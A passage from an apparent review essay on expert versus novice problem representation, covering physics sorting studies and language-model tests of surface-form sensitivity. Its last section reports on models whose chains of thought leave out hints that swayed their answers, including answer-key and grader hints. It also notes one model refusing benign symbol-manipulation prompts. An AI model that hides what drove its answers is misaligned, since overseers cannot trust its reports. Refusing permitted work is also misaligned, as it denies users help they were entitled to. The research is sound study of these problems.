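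The group also asked which features had led people to their approach. The students named things in the text, such as friction and pulleys, while the physicists named properties they had inferred, such as "before and after situation" or "no external force". In a related task, novices and graduate students circled mostly the same words as important for judging how hard a problem was, so the novices seem to have noticed the right words but inferred less from them.

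The physicists' answers about which features led them to an approach are weaker evidence than the approaches themselves. Asking people what led to a choice invites the kind of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, and a physics teacher could give a plausible reason even if it didn't guide the choice. The two physicists also cited quite different features, even though they agreed on the laws. Of the 24 features in their list, 14 came from only one of them. Chi and colleagues attributed this to differences in what each physicist knew, but the physicists may have worked out some of these reasons afterwards.

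### What solving aloud did not show

The companion chapter also reports a less well-known experiment that used ordinary think-aloud protocols. Two physics professors and two first-year physics students with A grades solved five mechanics problems aloud. The professors made mistakes on an average of one problem in five, compared with three in five for the students, but most other measures didn't distinguish the two groups.

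The number of equations varied more from problem to problem than between professors and students. The number of diagrams did not differ consistently between the two groups. On average, the professors drew 12.75 inferences that went beyond the text and the students drew 10.58, but the difference was not reliable. The professors took longer over their correct solutions, at 9.0 minutes against 4.2, mostly because one of the students solved only one problem correctly, and it was a short one.

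The group had expected to see a pattern that the physicist Jill Larkin reported in 1979, in which an expert produced equations in quick bursts separated by pauses, while a novice did not. Larkin took this to mean that experts store related equations together, so that recalling one brings back the others. In the new protocols, however, the students produced more equations in quick succession than the professors did. The students said that when they were stuck, they wrote down every related equation they could think of and looked for hints. Drawing a diagram of the forces on an object can also lead to several equations at once.

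A burst of equations can therefore come from an expert's well-organised memory or from a student who doesn't know what to do next. The experiment had only four people, so it doesn't refute Larkin's theory, and Chi and colleagues still thought that experts might store equations differently. But it does show that the timing of equations can't establish that difference unless other causes of the bursts are ruled out.

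What the solvers said was more informative than how often they said it. In one problem, a block slides down a slope of angle $\phi$ at constant speed. Someone then pushes it back up with initial speed $V_0$, and the solver must find how far it goes. One professor began by remarking that the coefficient of friction "must be related" to the angle. Since the speed is constant on the way down, friction exactly balances the pull of gravity along the slope, so

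$$\mu mg\cos\phi = mg\sin\phi, \qquad \mu = \tan\phi.$$

On the way up, friction and gravity both slow the block. The deceleration is therefore $2g\sin\phi$, and the distance is

$$x = \frac{V_0^2}{4g\sin\phi}.$$

One of the students also realised that the forces must balance on the way down, and he wrote all the equations he needed. But he never worked out that $\mu = \tan\phi$, so his final answer still contained $\mu$. He also lost a factor of 2. Someone who knows physics can see where the student went wrong, but counting equations would not reveal the difference between these two protocols. The group traced many of the students' errors to wrong or missing inferences.

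Chi and colleagues concluded that solution protocols offer "limited insights to the processes of representation" and turned to other tasks, including the sorting studies. Someone solving a problem has no reason to say what type of problem it is. An expert may be especially unlikely to, because people tend not to report practised steps. The expert may simply begin with an equation, but so might a student who chose the same equation because it contained the right letters.

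This is mainly a weakness of having people solve problems and relying on them to mention how they represent them. The people in Study Four also thought aloud, but they were asked which approach they would take, and their protocols did show a difference between experts and novices. The drawback is that the question may prompt people to think about principles they would otherwise have ignored.

### The same difficulty in chess

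According to the companion chapter, Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters and weaker players considered similar numbers of moves and looked about equally far ahead, so these measures did not explain why the masters played better. He then showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Masters remembered far more than novices did.

William Chase and Herbert Simon later found that this advantage disappeared when the pieces stood in random places, so the masters didn't just have better memories. Chase and Simon also used pauses during recall to estimate which pieces a player remembered as a unit. A master's unit contained three to six pieces, such as a castled king and its surroundings, while a novice's was a single piece. Masters and novices recalled about the same number of units.

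The random positions make this experiment convincing. They keep the pieces and the board but remove the familiar relations among the pieces, so the master's loss of advantage shows that the advantage depended on those relations. The pauses are weaker evidence, much like Larkin's bursts, because a player might pause for other reasons. They also reveal only groups of nearby pieces, not larger patterns such as lines of attack across the board.

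Physics protocols did show some differences in strategy. In a 1978 study by Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon, an expert worked forwards and a novice worked backwards, as in the gas-pressure problem. The novice also commented on their own progress about five times per problem, compared with once for the expert. Neither pattern reliably indicates expertise. Larkin found that experts also planned backwards from the goal when problems became harder, and a solver may comment less because they are confident or because they aren't checking their work.

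### How well the sorting result has held up

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the sharp divide in Study One. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), which found that GPT-5 Thinking did not sort 60 exam questions the way a novice would, calls card sorting "notoriously difficult to replicate". Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report from an informal survey of physics education researchers that most replication attempts fail and the failures go unpublished. The published record therefore probably makes the effect look more reliable than it is.

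The choice of problems seems to matter a great deal. Wolf and colleagues describe a study by Henry Veldhuis with 94 introductory students, 5 more advanced students and 20 professors. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook-style problems. He also used two sets that crossed the objects in the problems with the laws needed to solve them. The professors sorted these by law, as Chi's group would have predicted, but the students sorted them in a more complicated way than by object.

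Wolf and colleagues then had 18 physics professors and 23 students sort 50 problems. They compared the contents of people's groups, because two people can both name a group "conservation of energy" and put different problems in it. For each pair of sorters, they counted how many pairs of problems one had grouped together and the other had not. The largest source of variation was whether people made a few big groups ("stackers") or many small ones ("spreaders"), which had little to do with expertise. The second largest was the difference between professors and students.

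Part of that ranking follows from counting pairs. One pile of 20 problems contains 190 pairs, while four piles of five contain only 40 in total. If a stacker puts 20 energy problems in one pile and a spreader divides them equally into four kinds of energy problem, they differ on 150 pairs, although both sorted by the same law. A researcher who ignores pile size could therefore easily mistake a habit of making fewer or more piles for a difference in understanding. The result doesn't show that expertise hardly matters.

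The team also found that some subsets of the 50 problems separated professors and students sharply, while many others didn't separate them at all. In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) found that the problems in the successful sets were easy, came from a wide range of textbook chapters and needed different solution methods. He described such a set as "rigged", which is a little unfair because a good test often needs carefully chosen items. But a result from a set chosen to separate the groups can't show how often surface features mislead novices in ordinary coursework.

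Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, tested much larger groups. They gave 25 problems to 180 students in a calculus-based course, 223 students in two algebra-based courses, 21 graduate students and 7 professors. Most of the original cards have been lost, but one algebra-based class of 109 students received the seven problems that researchers can still identify. The table compares the share of people who used each category at least once.

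| Category | Eight novices in 1981, all 24 problems | 109 students, the seven surviving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 0% | 18% |
| Energy principles | 0% | 31% |
| Inclined planes | 50% | 19% |

The comparison is rough, because the 1981 figures count "work plus second law" under work, the other problems in the two sets differed, and eight volunteers may not have been typical students. Teaching may also have changed, partly in response to Chi's work. Even so, the later students didn't sort only by objects.

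Mason and Singh judged each category by whether it was based on a suitable principle. The graduate students did better than the students in the calculus-based course, but the two groups overlapped a lot, and the professors did much better than both. The 1981 study had used graduate students as its experts. Comparing groups labelled "expert" and "novice" can hide that many people in each group would fit better in the other.

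The professors also sometimes chose the wrong principle, or only one of the two that a problem needed. When Mason and Singh asked some of them to reconsider or outline a solution, those professors corrected their mistakes. A quick sort can therefore underestimate how well a person would understand a problem while solving it.

### Whether sorting predicts solving

The categories novices choose may also fail to show everything they know. Mason and Singh asked a few people to think aloud while sorting physics problems, and some students chose "friction" as a category even though they knew that Newton's second law would solve the problem. One said that "force" was too vague because it covered so many problems. Professors were more comfortable with broad categories.

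People may also have several levels of category and report only one. In another of the Pittsburgh studies, 16 people sorted 40 problems, then split their groups further or combined them. One expert made six groups, mostly based on laws, and combined them into two, conservation laws and equations of motion. When this expert split the six groups, the smaller groups were often based on physical details, as in "tension problems". On the sorting score above, the expert could get +1 at one level of detail and 0 at another with the same knowledge of physics.

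In 1989, Pamela Hardiman, Robert Dufresne and Jose Mestre looked for a direct link between how people group problems and how well they solve them. They asked people to judge whether pairs of problems would have similar solutions, which avoids the differences in how many piles people make in sorting tasks. Novices who relied more on principles judged the pairs more like experts did and tended to score higher when solving problems. Surface features also had some influence on experts' judgements.

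This supports a link between sorting by principle and skill, but it is only a correlation, and more practice or ability could improve both. It also allows for many individual exceptions. Mason and Singh point out that a student who sorts a problem badly may know which principle solves it, and that one who sorts it correctly may still be unable to carry out the solution.

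## Testing language models for surface and deep representations

Researchers can give a language model the same sorting task that Chi's group gave physicists. In 2025, Gerd Kortemeyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich and one of Wolf's co-authors, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. He replaced the original cards with 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his own final exams, uploaded them in one batch, and asked the model to sort them by "similarity of solution".

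The model produced 18 groups, with names such as "momentum & collisions", "rotation & torque" and "circuits", and none for slopes or springs. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* concludes that the grouping was not novice-like, and the experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion.

Many of the groups match textbook chapters, so a sorter can correctly place a lens question under optics just by noticing the word "lens", without knowing how to solve it. The mechanics questions are a better test because methods based on force, energy and momentum can apply to the same objects. However, Kortemeyer didn't vary the objects and laws independently, as Chi's group did in their second study.

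He also reports only one sort. A model starts afresh in each conversation, so a researcher could easily repeat the task hundreds of times, shuffle the questions each time, and count how often any two are grouped together. The questions didn't come from a textbook, so the model probably hadn't seen them in that form. But it had very likely seen descriptions of Chi's study, and may have learned from them what an expert's sort looks like.

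Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a 2026 model. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) came closer to varying wording and structure independently, though in mathematics. It used 500 competition problems, each with equivalents in different words and about three decoys that kept the words but changed the mathematics. One decoy only reversed an inequality sign. Two search tools had to find the equivalent among 117,088 problems by comparing numerical summaries of the texts. When the rewording was heavy, neither tool ever ranked the equivalent first.

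Search tools of this kind don't reason, so Rashid and Kellis also showed language models the top ten results and asked them to pick the match. With the better search tool and heavy rewording, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the equivalent 44% of the time when it was on the list, compared with about 11% for GLM-5.2 and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A random pick would be right 10% of the time, so Haiku did worse than chance, presumably because the decoys misled it. Flash-Lite's gains were about 20 points larger on problems from famous competitions, so some of its success probably came from memory. The result may not hold for the strongest models of the time, since none of the three was among them.

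### The elevator problem

Kortemeyer also gave GPT-5 Thinking a problem that catches students who put numbers into formulas without thinking about the physics. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale together have a mass of 815 kilograms, and the tension in the cable is 9,410 newtons. The task is to find the scale's reading, first on Earth, then on the Moon with the same tension and gravity assumed to be a fifth as strong, and finally back on Earth with a 12-kilogram toddler in the woman's place.

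Let $m$ be the person's mass, $M$ the total mass, $T$ the tension, $N$ the scale reading and $a$ the upward acceleration. Newton's second law applies to everything hanging from the cable and to the person alone:

$$T - Mg = Ma, \qquad N - mg = ma.$$

The first equation gives $g + a = T/M$. Putting that into the second gives

$$N = m(g+a) = \frac{m}{M}\,T,$$

so gravity cancels.

| Situation | Correct reading | Tempting wrong answer |
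|---|---|---|
| Woman on Earth | 60/875 × 9,410 = 645 N | |
| Woman on the Moon | 645 N | 129 N, from a fifth of the gravity |
| Toddler on Earth | 12/827 × 9,410 = 137 N | 129 N, from a fifth of the mass |

For the toddler, we can learn a lot about the solver's method from the numerical answer alone. The total mass falls from 875 to 827 kilograms when the toddler replaces the woman, so the toddler's reading is slightly more than a fifth of hers. A solver who answers 129 has almost certainly just divided the woman's reading by five, while one who answers 137 has not.

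The Moon question is less revealing because two methods give the same answer, 645. A solver may see that gravity cancels and write the answer at once, or may calculate the new acceleration, 9,410/875 − 1.96 = 8.79, and then 60 × (1.96 + 8.79). Only the written solution shows which method the solver used. GPT-5 Thinking derived the formula in symbols, wrote that the reading didn't depend on gravity, and took the Moon answer straight from the formula. It then added the longer calculation as a check. When Kortemeyer told it to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method hardly changed.

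This looks like expert work, but the model may have learned both the problem and its lesson from Kortemeyer's 2016 article on the problem or from similar material. A small change to the problem would help rule this out. If the tension on the Moon were also a fifth as large, the scale would read 129 newtons, but a solver who only remembered that the Moon makes no difference would still answer 645.

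The length of a solution can also hint at the method. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 380 new physics problems, each quickly solvable with a single principle. One has a five-by-five grid of points joined by equal resistors, with one corner at 0 volts, the opposite corner at $V$, and a third corner at $V/2$. Flipping the grid over the diagonal through the third corner swaps 0 and $V$, so every point on that diagonal must be at $V/2$. A solver who misses the symmetry has to solve equations for 22 unknown voltages.

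Reasoning models from early 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, wrote roughly 10,000 tokens per problem. Xu and colleagues estimated that a physicist would need about 100, and took the difference as a sign that the models weren't using the principles. Some of the models' answers were also wrong, which supports the criticism, but length is weak evidence on its own. A model may identify the symmetry in its second line and use the next 9,000 tokens to check it, while a physicist does most of the checking silently or not at all.

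### Measuring dependence on structure

Some researchers skip sorting and instead alter a question to see how the model's answer changes. They can easily change the wording and keep the structure, but any change to the structure also changes some of the words, so a different answer could be due to either the new structure or the new wording.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, dealt with this by subtraction. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and altered each in two ways, once changing the structure and once changing only the wording, by a similar amount. Their measure, which they call the approximated direct causal effect, is

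$$P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{structure and wording altered}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{only wording altered}).$$

Hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" makes the question unanswerable, but hiding "is" doesn't change the answer, 1,000. Suppose a model changes its answer on 90% of questions when a number is missing and on 15% when an unimportant word is missing. Its score is the difference, 0.75. A model that depended only on structure would score 1.

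Researchers tested twelve models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five tasks covering arithmetic, word problems, scrambled words, logical entailment and common sense. Most scores were positive, and they rose with accuracy. A copy of Llama 3 with random weights scored zero. The OpenAI and Anthropic models depended more on structure than on wording. The open models were more sensitive to wording, but less so as they got larger.

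Han and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on online comments in which mentions of certain groups tended to appear with toxic language. As they strengthened this link, accuracy on comments that fit the pattern stayed high, but the score fell. The score can therefore reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a model represents the structure. A program that had memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers, and scanned each question for two numbers, would score a perfect 1, because hiding the 50 would break it and hiding "is" would not. The measure also depends on the quality of the altered questions. For example, one question about what people practise by wrapping gifts in newspaper gives "money" as the correct answer.

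### When rewording does some of the work

Two other studies changed the form of mathematics problems while trying to keep the mathematics the same. In Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, the starting point was 85 school algebra problems from a 1981 study of how people solve them. In one, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3 miles per hour, and takes six hours in all. How far did he go? The same problem appears as an equation,

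$$x\left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 6,$$

as a description of that equation in words, and as a story with new numbers. The answer to the original is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles.

The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.3, had to reply with only the final answer. All of them got some problems right in one form and wrong in another, although the sampling settings kept randomness to a minimum. Nath and colleagues call this sensitivity to form substantial in their summary, but describe the gaps in average accuracy as modest. Their significance tests compare answering directly with writing a program, so they don't show whether any difference between two forms was larger than chance would produce.

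The equation and story versions of a problem also require different work. Someone given the equation no longer has to realise that the two travel times add up to six hours, which is the step that requires a representation of George's trip. A model that solves the equation but not the story problem may have trouble building that representation, and calling this a reaction to surface form understates the failure. Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

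Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested five small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of school word problems. For each question a model got wrong, they found a grammatically similar one it got right and had Llama 3 rewrite the failed question in that style. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points. On GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, Mistral went from 48% to 60% and Qwen from 85% to 89%.

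Only the failed questions were reworded, so accuracy could not have gone down. Any rewording would probably correct some wrong answers by luck, and rewording the questions the model got right might have introduced just as many errors. Showing that the familiar grammar helped would require rewording every question, some of them in an unfamiliar style. The rewording may also have simplified the task. For example, a description of Luke noticing things about his sandcastles at the beach was replaced with a plain statement that his castle has four levels, each half the size of the one below.

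Williamson and colleagues also found that models failed more often on GSM8K questions with high grammatical complexity scores. But the score largely counts content words, so any long problem scores high, and long problems tend to need more steps.

### Familiar wording with a different answer

The opposite kind of test keeps a problem looking familiar but changes what it requires. Mathematics teachers have used such problems with children for decades. For example, if Steve has four 2.5-metre planks, how many 1-metre planks can he cut from them? Dividing the total length of 10 metres by 1 gives 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre pieces, with half a metre left over, so the answer is 8. In a French study from 1980, children were told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. 78% of the first- and second-graders gave a number, typically 36.

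In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 213 studies that tested language models on word problems, 146 of which used GSM8K, where the real-world setting hardly ever matters. They then gave five OpenAI models 287 problems, five times each, and graded the answers by hand.

| Problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
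| GSM8K sample | 83% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| From mathematics education | 79% | 99.6% | 100% | 98% |
| Classic trick problems | 51% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The education problems included 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Students had solved 41% of these on average. Since the models might have memorised them, the team wrote 20 new problems with the same mathematics in other settings. o3 solved all 20 new problems, so its score on the PISA problems didn't depend on having seen them.

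Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models have mastered a superficial procedure. They reason that a model predicts tokens and so goes straight from text to solution without picturing the situation. But o3 also predicts tokens, and it dealt sensibly with 85% of the problems that needed real-world knowledge, so token prediction alone can't explain the failures. The prompt also described the task as solving a mathematical word problem, which may have encouraged numerical answers much as a classroom does.

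*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) provides a more demanding example, an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, one of the two sheep is secretly valuable, and the contestant wants that sheep instead of the car. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one.

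Before the host acts, the contestant's door is equally likely to hide the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host picks between two sheep and reveals the ordinary one half the time. The ordinary sheep is now in plain view, so it can't be behind the contestant's door. The chance of already having the valuable sheep is therefore

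$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the contestant should stay. Several models said to switch.

Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without a chain of thought. They also disguised well-known puzzles while keeping the answers the same, and performance fell by over 20% on average. The models that did worst on the disguised puzzles wrote no chain of thought. The whole set of counterintuitive problems had only 20 items, and some stronger models still recognised the originals, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

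The Einstellung effect, a term from psychology, is the habit of applying a familiar solution to a problem it no longer fits. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with medical cases that look typical but contain subtle evidence against the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than weaker models at ordinary diagnosis, but in these cases it gave the obvious, wrong diagnosis more often, at a reported rate of 60.9%.

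### Which failures have faded

The best-known evidence of fragility is GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 65% when Mirzadeh's team added one irrelevant sentence, and the team took this as a sign of pattern matching instead of reasoning.

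Changing the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference to accuracy. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, wrote a chain of thought for each problem and scored 1.3 percentage points lower on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals. The experiment didn't add an irrelevant sentence to the problems, so it doesn't show whether the larger drop in accuracy that such a sentence caused has also disappeared.

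Odd layouts also affect the leading models less than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents competition problems in 13 altered forms, such as text that winds back and forth across the page. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some open-weight models fell to zero on the hardest layouts. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but largely because it refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, though they reveal almost nothing about the model's mathematical ability.

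*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a cleaner test of wording. A program generates a queue of people and describes each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob", with the sentences in scrambled order. The model has to say whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. A second version rewords some sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the sentences again.

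The researchers count how often the model gets both versions of a question right, because average accuracy can hide a lot of inconsistency. GPT-5-mini got one version right and the other wrong on 33% of the pairs. It still scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

Reasoning removed most of this inconsistency in GPT-5.4. The table shows its accuracy on queues of 4 to 1,024 people and on queues of 2,048.

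| GPT-5.4 | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 people, no reasoning | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Up to 1,024 people, high reasoning effort | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 2,048 people, high reasoning effort | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Scores fall a lot on the longest problems, but Jiang and Zhai also presented those problems differently, so length may not be the only cause. The good scores need some caution too, because a person at the end of a queue has only one neighbour and so appears in only one sentence. If Amy's only sentence puts her in front of Bob, she must be first, and the solver can answer without working out the rest of the queue. Asking about two people in the middle would prevent this shortcut.

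Models also adjust what they write when a problem's structure changes. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) uses 115 hard mathematics problems, each altered once in a simple way and once in a hard way. The small open model Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones, and its mix of problem-solving techniques changed more from the original on the hard versions. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the model just repeated the old method, since the hard versions may be harder to solve.

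The newest OpenAI model in any of these tests, GPT-5.4, is older than the GPT-6 Astra that Zhang used in the experiments on pictures, so the failures described here may have diminished further in newer models.

### What a wording effect shows

Mirzadeh and colleagues, like Avena and colleagues, hold that a solver who understood a problem wouldn't make mistakes when its wording changed. People make such mistakes too, but *Line Goes Up?* (2025) attributes theirs to lapses of attention and limited working memory, and models' to a failure to learn the structure of the task. One of the paper's examples is BERT, an early language model that solved logic problems almost perfectly when they resembled its training set but failed when researchers generated them in a different way.

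Other researchers doubt that people are so different. Williamson and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which experienced solvers used surface cues to recall a method. One of the physicists in Chi's fourth study did this when the word "dropped" made her think of energy.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on questions about everyday situations. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of him, and the same is true of a painting. But people were right somewhat less often about nearby objects such as paintings (58%) than about distant places (64%). Models tended to do poorly on the same kinds of question. A second group of 70 people retried some of the questions they had got wrong and often repeated their mistakes, so lapses of attention can't fully explain the errors. Studdiford and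 Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching.

Their participants were right only 71% of the time overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. If any sensitivity to irrelevant details ruled out understanding, most people would fail the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "anthropocentric bias" for holding models to standards that humans would not meet. It also notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice that models do not. But performance on everyday puzzles is weak evidence about expertise. A physicist who misjudges where a painting is in such a puzzle may never be misled about which law governs a falling block.

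Memorisation further complicates the argument. If a model has seen a puzzle and its answer in training, its score on the original is too high, and part of the drop on a disguised version comes from losing that advantage. The model might understand the disguised version as well as it would any new problem.

These explanations make different predictions about problems that nobody has published before.

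| Why wording matters | A new problem in two unfamiliar wordings | Familiar wording, new structure | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model matches wording and has no grasp of the structure | Scores vary with the wording | It gives the old answer | Helps little |
| Wording suggests a method, which the model can then check | Scores vary mainly when it answers at once | It may start with the old method but often drops it | Helps a lot |
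| The model remembers the published test | Scores are about equal | It gives the old answer to famous problems | Helps with new problems more than remembered ones |

The queue problems are the best evidence because a program generated them, so no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent when it answered at once and almost perfectly consistent when it reasoned first, at least for queues of up to 1,024 people. This result fits a solver that can check its first impression much better than it fits one with no grasp of the structure. However, the queue problems have a shortcut, so the check may have been shallow. The models that told the contestant to switch doors behaved more like the first or third row of the table.

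Physics still lacks a comparable test. Such a test would need new problems that vary the objects and the physical laws independently, and physicists working on the same problems under the same time limits as the models. Without the physicists' results, researchers could not tell how much sensitivity to wording is normal for an expert.

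## What chains of thought leave out and what they invent

People's reports of their thinking can omit something that influenced an answer or invent a step or reason that played no part in it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings, which had influenced their choices. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made.

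Like people's accounts of their own thinking, chains of thought can leave out what influenced an answer or invent reasons for it. Researchers can test for these faults more directly in models than in people. They can add a suspected influence to the question or edit the chain, then see whether the answer changes.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test for omission slips a hint into a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

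1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again in a new conversation, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains in those cases mention the hint.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{moved answers whose chains mention the hint}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hinted option}}$$

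Suppose a researcher adds hints to 100 questions and the model changes 40 of its answers to the hinted option. If the chains of thought for 10 of those 40 answers mention the hint, the score is 25%. The other 60 chains don't count, even if they discuss the hint, because the hint had no visible effect on those answers.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), and models then favoured (A) on new questions. Their chains of thought gave reasons for (A) but left out the pattern. The experiment closely resembles the stocking study, where position was also the hidden influence.

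In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases that counted, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. He scored the chains in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint. Second, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match, and a panel of three models judged the chains without a match.

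| Hint | Answers that moved | Score from Claude Sonnet 4 | Score from phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
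| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(A sixth hint put the wrong option in position (A), but it moved only 186 answers.)

How often models mention the professor hint depends on what counts as a mention. Nearly every chain contained a phrase about the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain that reads "the professor favours B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B would pass a phrase search, even though it presents the working as the reason for the answer. Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or their own past answer, but on the phrase-search scores they mention the professor hint more than any other.

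Scores also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Size didn't predict scores well. QwQ-32B scored 56.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which is about as large, scored 81.0%. One model could also acknowledge some hints much more often than others. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading program 96.4% of the time and the professor only 24.2%.

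DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the test by Chen's team. Young suggests that his hints may have been more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, or the model may have changed. Such a score therefore depends on the wording of the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Some answers may also have moved by chance. Young tried each hint 5,976 times, and with the hint about an earlier conversation, 11% of answers, or about 650, moved to the option it suggested. If 3% of all answers would have moved there without the hint, about 180 of those 650 chains had no influence to report, and counting them would make the model look less open than it was. Young used settings that keep randomness low, but adding any sentence to a prompt can shift an answer. A second control, with an irrelevant remark in place of the hint, would show how often that happens.

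Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a multiple-choice answer can be very short, so it may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

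### Whether an omission makes the report false

A chain of thought can leave out a hint without containing a false sentence. Nobody asked the model to list everything that influenced it, and Ericsson and Simon would expect gaps even in a careful person's protocol. The hint may also have only made the model consider option B more closely, where it found an argument, wrote it down and followed it. The chain would then accurately report the later part of the process but omit the beginning.

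In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain such gaps using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. A cooperative speaker says things that are relevant and well supported, and says as much as the listener needs. Training that rewards right answers tends to favour relevant, well-supported text because such text helps the model reach them, but this training gives the model no reason to include everything a reader would want to know.

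This is a good explanation of why models leave things out, but the omissions can still mislead readers. In Young's test, the model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so someone who read only its argument for the wrong option would misunderstand why it chose that option. The truth of each sentence hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether the model used a stolen answer key. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, so omissions can make a chain less faithful.

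The hint test doesn't show whether the written argument was fabricated. A researcher could find out by keeping the argument, removing the hint and the stated conclusion, and asking for the answer again. If the model still chose B, the argument would be enough to produce the answer, and the chain's main fault would be leaving out the hint. If the model returned to its original answer, the argument would probably have had little to do with the choice.

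Tests that use misleading hints may also overstate how openly models report what influences their everyday reasoning. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One plausible reason is that harmful hints conflict with the model's working and so need some comment, while helpful ones agree with it. Many cues in ordinary questions point towards the right answer, and a model could routinely use them without mentioning them.

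A strong hint can also change the reasoning it is supposed to test. Du and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal disputes in which readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The model disagreed with those readers in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint also reduced the share of chains with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, from 58% to 15%. It had mostly settled the answer before the model wrote anything, so chains written with the hint reveal little about how the model reasons without one.

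### Cutting a chain short and planting errors

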